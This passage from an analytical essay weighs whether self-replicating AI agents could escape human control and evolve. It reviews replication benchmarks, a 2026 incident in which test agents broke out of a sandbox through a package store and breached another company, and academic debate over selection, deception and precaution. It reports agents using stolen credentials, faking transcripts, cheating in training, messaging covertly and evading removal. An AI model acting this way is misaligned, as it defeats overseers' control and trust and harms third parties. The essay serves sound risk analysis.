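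- *Persistence.* One task is to build a system for controlling a network of machines from a distance.

AISI tested seven leading models, simulating outside services where it could. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine families. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time. It may be a fair measure for a program that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates the abilities of a program that a single failed attempt would expose.

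All the models failed the identity check. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get past more realistic defences around the weights. But some failures may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI saw some models identify that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, while others reported finishing tasks they had not attempted.

Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI doesn't seem to have published newer figures, so these are more than a year old. A separate benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), tested eight models and recorded success in 65% of model-task pairs.

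AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. Its tasks are simplified, and a real replicator would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. If each of four steps worked 60% of the time, all four would work only 13% of the time. Even 13% may be too high, because the models did better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping them running.

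Whether a program with a 13% success rate spreads depends on how often it can try. If each copy makes one attempt a month, and people shut down a fifth of all copies, old and new, by the end of the month, the monthly growth factor is 1.13 × 0.8, or about 0.9, so the population shrinks. With ten attempts a month, the factor would be about 1.8. Better defences could therefore help even if they stopped no attempts, provided they made failed attempts easier to notice.

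RepliBench tests the steps of replication separately. A model that fails some of them probably can't replicate, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could. Müller and colleagues cite two preprints with stronger claims. They say Pan and others showed in 2025 that AI systems could replicate without explicit prompting. They cite *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (May 2026) as evidence that models can copy themselves without authorisation by exploiting flaws in other computers.

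Sceptics dispute what such demonstrations imply. At the end of 2025, AISI reported no evidence that models try to replicate spontaneously. This doesn't contradict Pan and others, because a model might copy itself without being told to if copying helps with its task. In *What Does AI Want?*, a reply to Müller and colleagues, Boudry objects to inferring Darwinian evolution from AI behaviour. He argues that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone, so selection doesn't favour deception. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because he accepts that selection could eventually make them dangerous.

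### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked another company. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report the following month. OpenAI had been using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no direct internet connection. But they sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal package store.

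On 8 July, agents reached the public internet through the package store. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets and to download four private code repositories. They went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

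Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI attributes the behavior partly to tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these looked for another way to get a passing score.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package store. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the program that scored them worked.

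Some details in that account are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so they had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents were often unreliable. The link between the two companies is better supported, because OpenAI found that its agents had taken the same credentials that Hugging Face had already identified as stolen.

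Ray had wanted to restrict the peripheral devices available to evolving programs, and the package store was in effect such a device. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, so the agent went through the store. A Tierran organism could find a flaw in its containment only through mutations, whereas OpenAI's agents could look for flaws, write code to exploit them and tell other agents what had worked. An agent might therefore soon escape a sandbox with a few undiscovered flaws, even if the same sandbox could hold a digital organism indefinitely.

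People also missed chances to intervene. The first message appeared on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store offline, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and closed the routes they had used. Two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet again by another route.

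OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, twelve days after they got out and four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The agents had left enough evidence for Hugging Face to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

The conditions were unusual because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype it had trained to be persistent. OpenAI has since reported, as a preliminary result, that its agents can become more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This is somewhat reassuring about the products, but much less so about companies' internal research, which is where the attack happened.

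### Did anything replicate or evolve?

OpenAI's account describes no evolution, and no agent that copied its own weights or launched a copy of itself, although it doesn't address replication directly. The attack grew because OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of the new agents found the messages and joined in. The agents broke confinement by acting on other companies' machines, but as far as the account shows, the models kept running on OpenAI's machines and so did not escape.

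The agents did put smaller programs on other machines. One was a script on Hugging Face's workers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Agents installed it on each worker, and OpenAI doesn't describe the script as copying itself.

Still, the agents obtained much of what a replicator would need. They held stolen credentials and went unidentified by OpenAI for twelve days. They had also taken over a customer's rented container at Modal, a cloud computing company, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the container could have run a large model. They did not have the weights, and OpenAI describes no attempt to take them. The largest file transfer whose size it reports was 731 megabytes, about an eightieth of the 60 gigabytes in the earlier example.

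Useful techniques did spread among the agents. They developed several increasingly sophisticated ways to make their transcripts show commands they hadn't run, and shared them in messages. Wijk and colleagues found signs of such faking, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The spread resembled evolution in that successful techniques reached more agents. But an agent with a better technique did not produce more agents, so there was no selection among the agents themselves.

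OpenAI's training is a closer parallel to heritable change. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased during the training that produced the research model. Every agent that later ran on the model started with those tendencies. This is a little like the Avida experiment in which Ofria's test favoured organisms that evaded it. However, the organisms in Avida reproduced, whereas OpenAI adjusted a single model and decided how many agents would run on it.

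On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down every agent would not have been enough to undo what they had done, because later agents could continue from where they had stopped. OpenAI also had to rebuild the compromised systems.

### Which of the old limits remain

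Ray's two main reasons for confidence, the virtual machine and the brittleness of machine code, don't apply to AI agents. An agent's weights need powerful hardware, but companies rent that hardware to the public. And agents don't need a lucky mutation, because they can write code, see that it has failed and try something else.

Size and cost still limit AI agents' ability to replicate. A worm of a few hundred bytes can run on almost any computer with the right flaw, but a large model can run on relatively few, whose owners have good reason to notice if someone else is using them. This protection may weaken, because the cost of developing a system with a given level of ability has historically fallen quickly, according to AISI.

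Detection is a less dependable limit on replication. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, but six days later it shut down another version that it had since found running. OpenAI owned the machines and knew what it was looking for. Copies on machines with hundreds of different owners would be much harder to find.

An agent that overcame these limits would not necessarily evolve, because its copies would almost certainly all have the same weights. The copies could multiply, but they would be more like the 1988 worm than Tierra's programs.

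Identical copies could still adapt. When defenders blocked a virus, virus writers used to look for a way around the block. An agent can do some of that work itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they found a new way through the rebuilt package store. The lack of evolution is therefore less reassuring for AI agents than it was for worms.

The heritable differences that evolution needs could be in a short text file of instructions and notes rather than in the model's weights. An agent could give each copy this file, and the copy could edit it before passing it on. Text like this tolerates changes far better than machine code does. RepliBench tests whether a copy can make another copy, but not whether differences between copies accumulate over generations.

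## Would selection make self-replicating software harder to control?

An agent that copied itself along with an editable file of instructions would meet the conditions for evolution. Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether its descendants would become harder to control. Much of the dispute is about who decides which programs get copied.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

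*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, started the dispute. Hendrycks argued that natural selection applies wherever systems differ and compete, and that a selfish species usually does better than one that helps other species. He reasoned that competition will lead companies and armies to use AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, so the most successful agents will probably have undesirable traits.

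*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, uses "selfish" to describe any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless is selfish, even if it has no idea what a human is. So is an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that they understand less well.

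This definition lets Hendrycks avoid disputed claims about AI systems' goals, because he needs to assume only that some systems spread more widely than others. By contrast, according to a better-known argument for AI risk, called instrumental convergence, a sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep itself running because that helps with almost any goal.

But this definition of "selfish" is so broad that it would also cover a power loom that put weavers out of work, and power looms did not become hard to switch off. Competition could favour many traits that are selfish in this sense without favouring any that help a program evade control.

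### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that it must produce selfish systems. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The process becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents exert more direction over it from above.

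Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of animals, and think that even ruthless market competition could favour docility and obedience. Suppose a company trains ten versions of an assistant, and one of them tends to ignore instructions and copy itself onto spare servers. That version might leave the most descendants in the wild, but it leaves none in the company, because customers want an assistant that does what they ask and the developers delete it.

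Despite their reassurance, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger to human societies could be grave if superintelligent AIs went feral, meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez use "feral" more loosely, for something tame that slips out of control, such as the printing press during the Reformation. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it involves reproduction, which the printing press example does not.

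### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, between a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

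An ecosystem in this sense can still be confined. Tierra counts as one because nobody chose which organisms would reproduce, but its virtual machine kept them all inside.

Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, though they don't claim that AI has reached it. They think evolution could go much faster in that scenario than in nature. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their paper, explains that AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives an example from the paper. A language model might predict what function it needed to survive, then find and add code for it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

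None of this requires great intelligence. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects, as the announcement points out. *Robot Evolution* similarly argues that physical robots might do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal.

Müller and colleagues also argue that an efficient self-replicating system will sooner or later divert resources people need to survive, because it uses some of the same resources. That would follow if the number of copies kept growing, but a program with a growth factor below 1 would disappear long before it used up anything important.

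### Dogs, open models and self-rewriting agents

Many real cases are harder to classify than Tierra.

| Case | Who decides what gets copied | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Many owners with different aims | Breeder |
| Openly released models | Anyone who downloads or modifies one | Breeder, unless copies start making copies by themselves |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A procedure and tests that its designers chose | Breeder |
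| Self-copying agent on strangers' computers | Nobody | Ecosystem |

Müller and colleagues object that the comparison with domestication assumes central control. They think selection among open-weight models looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because anyone can copy and modify a model cheaply, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread.

Boudry answers that domestication had no central control either. Thousands of people with different preferences bred dogs, often without thinking of it as breeding. He adds that so many different aims make it less likely that AIs will all evolve into one dangerous type, just as dogs became many breeds.

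He is right that having many breeders is not the same as having none. But variety protects people only from dangers that require most AIs to turn out alike. Suppose 1,000 groups are modifying open models, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of releasing one that copies itself without permission. The chance that at least one group does so within a year is about 63%. Unlike a badly bred dog, which is a local problem, a single program of this kind could make many more.

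Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a developer releases a model. The developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and adversaries for offensive ability. Boudry replies that this is still breeding. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm comes from people's intentions rather than blind evolution.

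This distinction helps assign blame but is less useful for judging the risk. If criminals breed an agent to avoid detection and later lose control of it, the agent keeps that ability. A feral population could therefore start out with dangerous traits without having to evolve them.

Self-replicating AI might also start out with good traits. A reader of Boudry's essay commented that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because earlier breeding limits what they can become. Docile AI might stay docile after escaping human control for the same reason. But anyone who has an open model's weights can train it further, so it may lose its docility before it escapes.

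Boudry has the better case on the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues cite it as a sign that AI development is approaching the ecosystem scenario. Boudry notes that an agent's reproductive success depends largely on two sets of programming tests, both chosen by people. Selection by people can still produce a result that nobody wanted. In the GenProg experiments, for example, a program earned a perfect score by deleting the files of correct answers.

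A system could also move from one scenario to the other in small steps, for instance by letting agents decide when to start new agents. Rana and Singh argue that the distinction will be hard to use in regulation until someone defines it with measurable thresholds.

### Does selecting for intelligence erode control?

Müller and colleagues think domestication gives false comfort for another reason. Breeders have selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, which don't affect people's ability to control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues argue closes "the very gap that enables human control".

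Their account of breeding omits cases where people selected directly for tameness and the animals became easier to control, as in the fox experiment that Ecoffet and colleagues described. A trait that affects control can therefore evolve in the direction people want, provided they can measure it and keep selecting for it.

Boudry's counterexample is chess computers. Programmers have improved them for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for dominance doesn't come with intelligence, so somebody would have to program it in, or it would have to arise over thousands of generations of blind selection.

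Chess programs show that greater ability doesn't always weaken control, but chess is an unusually safe case. A chess program only chooses moves, and choosing better ones doesn't give it access to the rest of the computer. A coding agent, however, runs commands, and it can use the same skill to find flaws in a customer's software and in its own sandbox. Selecting for better coding therefore makes agents more capable of escaping, whether or not it gives them any tendency to try.

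The tendency may not require a drive for dominance either. In July 2026, after Boudry published his essay, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find out how a program scored them. The incident shows that capable agents can break out of confinement while pursuing an ordinary task, though it doesn't show that selection produces selfish AI.

In their reply to Boudry's commentary, Müller and colleagues add that breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous failure. If customers give it a million tasks a day, it will fail dangerously about ten times a day.

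Making an agent easier to control can also make it less useful. An agent that asks permission before every command is easy to supervise but slow, so many buyers would choose one that asks less often. Their purchases would then select against controllability, even though no buyer wanted a less controllable product.

### Does deception show that models have interests of their own?

According to Müller and colleagues, AI models are already competent at deception, and hidden triggers (cues that switch on behaviour a model doesn't otherwise show) can persist in them despite ordinary safety measures. Such traits make it harder for breeders to tell which systems are safe.

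Boudry thinks it is premature to call this deception, because language models learn from text by people, who often lie, and so continue a story with a lie where one would fit. He cites the AI safety researcher Séb Krier, who observed that a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. The same model will declare undying love in a romance. On this view, a model can write a lie without having any interests of its own.

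Boudry doesn't think that selection produced this behaviour either. In his view, it currently works against deception, because companies retrain models that deceive people.

Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. The system might use that leverage to gain other abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary.

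Boudry is probably right about the origin, since nobody has shown that deception in current models came from competition among self-copying agents. His point about retraining is weaker, because developers can correct only what they detect. Suppose 10 of 100 versions of a model deceive people, and developers find and delete eight. The deceptive share falls from 10% to about 2%, but the tests missed all the deceptive versions that remain.

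Retraining can also teach models to hide misbehaviour. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 study by Baker and others in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour that was visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal it instead of stopping. Ofria's Avida organisms had no stories to imitate, but they evolved a similar behaviour, stopping replication only on the inputs used in his test.

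### Does imperfect removal breed evasion?

Both sides agree that feral programs would be very hard to eliminate. Müller and colleagues argue that any control that is less than 100% effective will select for the ability to evade it. Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics, which have driven the evolution of resistant bacteria.

Whether the evasive programs then take over depends on how fast programs copy themselves and what share of the copies is deleted. Suppose each program becomes 20 copies in every round, counting itself. A removal tool then deletes 99% of ordinary copies, but only 90% of copies with an evasive mutation. Each round therefore multiplies the number of ordinary programs by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 and the number of evasive ones by 20 × 0.1 = 2. Starting from a million ordinary programs and one evasive program, after ten rounds there are, on average, 0.1 ordinary programs and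 1,024 evasive ones.

Now suppose someone improves the tool so that it deletes 96% of evasive copies. Their growth factor falls to 0.8, so they die out too. Evasive copies are still four times as likely to survive as ordinary ones, so their share of the remaining programs grows even as the whole population dies out.

Imperfect removal can therefore favour programs that evade it and still succeed. In this example, it succeeds if it catches more than 95% of every type of program. In general, if each program becomes R copies per round, removal has to catch more than 1 − 1/R of them, which is 50% if R is 2 and 99.9% if R is 1,000. Slower copying reduces the share that removal has to catch, and the large size of AI models may slow their copying.

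The main complication is that new variants may evade removal. With removal at 99%, the million ordinary programs make about 25 million copies before they die out. If one copy in 100 million has a mutation that the tool usually misses, there is about a 22% chance that at least one such mutant appears. If the rate is one in a million, about 25 will appear. With removal at 96%, the ordinary programs would still die out, but they would first make about 100 million copies, giving four times as many chances for such a mutant to appear.

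Fast removal is therefore better than slow removal, even when both would eventually work. But the calculation assumes that mutations are random. An AI agent that can work out why the tool caught other copies might find a way round it on purpose, and low mutation rates would then offer much less protection.

Some ways of removing programs also don't favour those that hide better. Cutting the power to a data centre stops every program running there, however well hidden. It still favours programs with copies elsewhere, as Ray found when his random "apocalypse" kept digital organisms migrating between machines.

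In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Eradication did not require perfect control, since vaccination never reached everyone. But such successes are rare, which is a reason not to count on another.

### When AI systems design their successors

Boudry and Müller and colleagues argue mostly from analogies with living things. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead models AI systems that write their own successors. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI might change almost everything about its successor in one generation. Harris therefore represents evolution as a branching tree on which no lineage returns to an earlier program.

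People control fitness in this model by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive. This makes it a breeder scenario, but one in which the programs design their own successors and people don't control which ones they propose.

Harris shows that average fitness can fall in a population of programs that propose their own successors. If each program proposed only a successor slightly worse than itself, fitness could fall to zero. In a biological population without mutation, by contrast, average fitness never falls, a result that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher.

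A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent. This is the value that Z(s)^(1/s) approaches as s grows, where Z(s) is the size of the program's line of descendants after s generations. It is the line's average growth factor per generation, found by multiplying the growth factors of s successive generations and taking the s-th root.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has grown from 1 program to 3 and B's from 1 to 512, even though A was the fitter of the two original programs. Selection favours programs that design successful descendants, and testing a program's own performance might not reveal whether it does.

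Fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. But fitness may not match what is good for people. If the two are only correlated and outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, a catastrophe can occur even when fitness reaches its maximum.

Harris also considers a case where deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness. Evolution then selects for both ability and deception, so a less able program can win. For example, a program that earns 6 points for ability and 3 for deception beats one that earns 8 for ability and none for deception, by 9 points to 8.

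Harris's model supports Müller and colleagues' doubts about breeding only if deception helps AIs reproduce. Harris assumes that it does, so his mathematics doesn't show how often this happens. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for flattering an evaluator, but AIs could still gain by tampering with the test, as GenProg did. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment to human behaviour, both of which OpenAI's agents showed in 2026.

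### When AI depends on people

In Lo and Zhao's model, people and AI affect each other's growth. An AI system can spend some of its resources helping people or use them all to replicate. Lo and Zhao find a condition under which helping survives selection, even though it immediately leaves the system fewer resources for replication.

AI systems from the same line share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can affect all of them at once. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. If people preferentially restore systems that have been helpful, being helpful improves a system's chances of being restored after a shared failure.

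Selection can favour a mixture of selfish and helpful systems. For example, suppose a purely selfish line doubles in each normal round, while a purely helpful one grows by half. Every fifth round brings a failure, after which people restore 80% of helpful systems but only 10% of selfish ones. Over five rounds, the selfish line grows by a factor of 2⁴ × 0.1 = 1.6, and the helpful line by 1.5⁴ × 0.8, or about 4.1. A line that is half helpful and half selfish in every round grows by a factor of about 4.2, slightly more than either.

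Helpful systems lose their advantage if people can't tell them from selfish ones. If people restored 80% of both, the selfish line would grow by a factor of 12.8. The advantage also disappears if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. Lo and Zhao find that selection favours no helpfulness at all if the accuracy of human judgement falls below a certain level or AI independence rises above one.

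People may also stop checking which systems deserve restoration. Checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent the human population from declining. In the model, AI can't drive people to extinction as long as it can't restore itself, because its own numbers fall without people's help.

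Their result on penalties applies to the breeder scenario. Selfish behaviour still has the advantage if penalties for it are too weak, but if they are too strong and evaluation is imperfect, faking compliance or evading control can work better than complying. Real compliance does best only between these extremes. When controls end, helpfulness gradually declines unless people keep rewarding it in another way.

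These results describe a simplified population, and it is hard to say how closely companies and their models resemble it. Lo and Zhao assume, for instance, that selfish systems harm people, and do more harm as their numbers grow. The model is mainly useful for showing that AI's dependence on people favours helpful AI only while people can recognise it and choose to support it.

### A simulated market of language models

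Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, experimented with populations of 20 agents that solved arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers. The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task.

Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one. The same language model created the new agent's prompt by rewriting a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

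The agents had no information about the payments or the risk of bankruptcy. They received no feedback and had no memory, so they couldn't plan around the rules.

After 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs of each market, the populations had moved in opposite directions:

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens used, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
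| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged agents for tokens. The market didn't reward wrong answers, but it selected for short answers, and agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single founder.

Selection had a lot of room to improve the agents at the start, when the average agent lost about 209 units per round in the token market and about 215 in the accuracy market. At the end, the average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units per round, so the population might have continued to change.

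In the control condition, which had no selection, the experimenters removed two random agents each round and chose parents at random. Accuracy still rose, although the change was not statistically significant. The language model may tend to rewrite prompts in ways that encourage more detailed answers even without selection. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection, but not the increase in tokens when errors carried a fine.

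This experiment is direct evidence that selecting for one trait can change another that people care about, but not that software evolves to escape, because the experimenters ran the market, controlled every replacement and gave the agents nothing to evade. Anyone who knew that models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps could also have predicted the drop in accuracy, and Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task partly for that reason. They expect other links between traits to be harder to predict.

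### What remains in dispute

Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that controlled breeding differs from blind evolution, that blind evolution of AI in the wild would be dangerous, and that self-replicating agents should not be released. They disagree about how soon blind evolution in the wild might happen and how bad it would be.

Müller and colleagues warned of a possible "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry called this overblown, because the coronavirus's ancestors had evolved by natural selection in bats and other animals for millions of years, whereas people have controlled AI's evolution from the beginning. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach people, and that stricter rules could have closed off those routes.

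That answer makes the comparison a reason to act early, but it doesn't show that the danger is close. They also appeal to the "converging 'intuition'" they share with Hendrycks, although the title of their reply warns against leaving the threat to intuition. The recent demonstrations that software can copy itself are better evidence, though they don't show it evolving.

The disagreement about severity depends on how fast defenders could respond. Boudry expects a long contest in which feral AIs would have to compete with well-behaved AIs working for people. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if one system improved so quickly that nobody had time to react. Müller and colleagues think AI could evolve far faster than living things do, so they want humans to have "absolute and complete" central control over its reproduction. The removal example suggests that less complete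 control could still work, but only if people catch new variants faster than the programs produce them.

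## How much precaution does an uncertain risk of escape justify?

Müller and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how dangerous evolvable AI is, and they advise against confident predictions of when the danger might come. They still want regulation now, and they appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that people should sometimes guard against a harm before scientists have shown that it will happen. Depending on its wording, the principle could justify anything from unplugging a network cable to banning a field of research.

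### Weak and strong versions

Müller and colleagues quote Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment.

This rule is modest. It removes one excuse for delay, but only where the damage could be serious or irreversible, and states can still reject measures that aren't cost-effective. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises the precautionary principle but considers weak versions like this one sensible.

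The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one of the stronger versions, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote at the Wingspread conference in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if the harm would not be serious. If similar rules covered software, the Wingspread version would require precautions against a program of a few kilobytes that only copies itself, because somebody would have to spend time deleting the copies. The Rio version would not require them, because that harm is not serious.

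Müller and colleagues start from the weak version but go well beyond it. They argue that because some experts think human society could collapse, "the only acceptable action" is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Principle 15 does not require this. A person can agree that uncertainty is no excuse for delay and still ask how likely the worst outcome is. Müller and colleagues' rule also lets the most alarmed expert determine policy, so if 99 experts expect a nuisance and one expects collapse, policymakers would have to prepare for collapse.

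Boudry argues that knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone an expert on what it takes for a system to have goals or interests, which psychologists and biologists have studied for much longer. That may be a fair criticism of some AI forecasters, but it hardly applies to Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists.

### What people lose by being cautious

Boudry's main objection is that the principle counts the risks of a new technology but ignores the benefits people lose by doing without it. By his account, opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution, and opposition to Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. And when Denmark and other countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, they exposed people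 to COVID, which caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

These cases count against the strong version more than the Rio version, since a government that weighed the suspension properly would have considered the harm from COVID. They also involve harms that people could measure, such as radiation doses and blood clots. Nobody has comparable figures for the escape of an evolving program. Boudry doesn't claim that the dangers of AI are as exaggerated as those of nuclear power, and he says that if the experts who warn of collapse are right, no benefit would be worth the gamble.

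How much people lose also depends on what a rule restricts. Biologists lose almost nothing by keeping Avida's organisms on a virtual machine. People would lose far more if a rule forbade AI agents to start other agents, because companies already run large numbers of agents.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends a narrower rule of taking precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. For lesser risks, Sunstein relies on cost-benefit analysis, according to a review of his work in the magazine *America*. He gives three reasons for the rule. He thinks people sometimes underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophic loss matters, and that politicians delay precautions that cost money now and bring benefits in the distant future. His third reason is the difference between risk, where people can put a probability on an outcome, and uncertainty,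 where they can't.

This rule supports Müller and colleagues only if an escape could cause a catastrophe. It is hard to describe how a Tierran organism could cause one, but easier to describe how an AI agent that can break into computers and copy itself could.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year, and an escape would do $1 trillion of damage, about a hundred times as much as the NotPetya malware did. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if

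reduction in yearly probability × $1 trillion > $10 million,

which means that it has to lower the yearly probability of an escape by more than 1 in 100,000. What matters is the reduction, not the probability itself. If the safeguard prevents only a tenth of escapes, the yearly risk without it has to be above 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose two analysts agree about the price and the damage but disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much the safeguard lowers the yearly probability. The first estimates a reduction of 1 in 10,000, which would save $100 million a year on average, ten times the safeguard's cost, so the first should buy it. The second estimates a reduction of 1 in 10 million, which would save $100,000 a year, a hundredth of the cost, so the second should not buy it.

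The lost benefits that Boudry describes also count as a cost. If the safeguard also prevents research worth $190 million a year, its total cost is $200 million and the break-even point rises to 1 in 5,000. Even the more worried analyst should then reject it. The size of the harm matters just as much. If the damage were $10 billion, roughly what NotPetya caused, the original $10 million safeguard would have to lower the yearly probability by more than 1 in 1,000 to be worthwhile.

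Experience can't show which analyst is right. It would take about 300,000 years without an escape to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the yearly probability is below 1 in 100,000. There have been fewer than 40 such years since the worm of 1988, and computers have changed enormously in that time.

### When nobody can defend an estimate

One way to proceed is to weight each analyst's estimate by the chance that it is right. If the worried analyst has a 10% chance of being right and the relaxed one has a 90% chance, the average reduction in risk is just over 1 in 100,000. The safeguard is then barely justified, and it clearly isn't if the worried analyst's chance is only 1%. Weighting the estimates is easier than choosing between them, but the 10% is also a guess.

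Müller and colleagues would plan for the worst case instead, but caution has worst cases too. If governments banned research on evolving programs and somebody released one anyway, defenders would know less about how to stop it. Boudry expects that people will need docile AI systems to hunt down feral ones, so a rule that held back the docile ones could make an outbreak worse. Comparing the worst case of caution with the worst case of inaction requires estimating how likely each is, and planning for the worst case was supposed to avoid that estimate.

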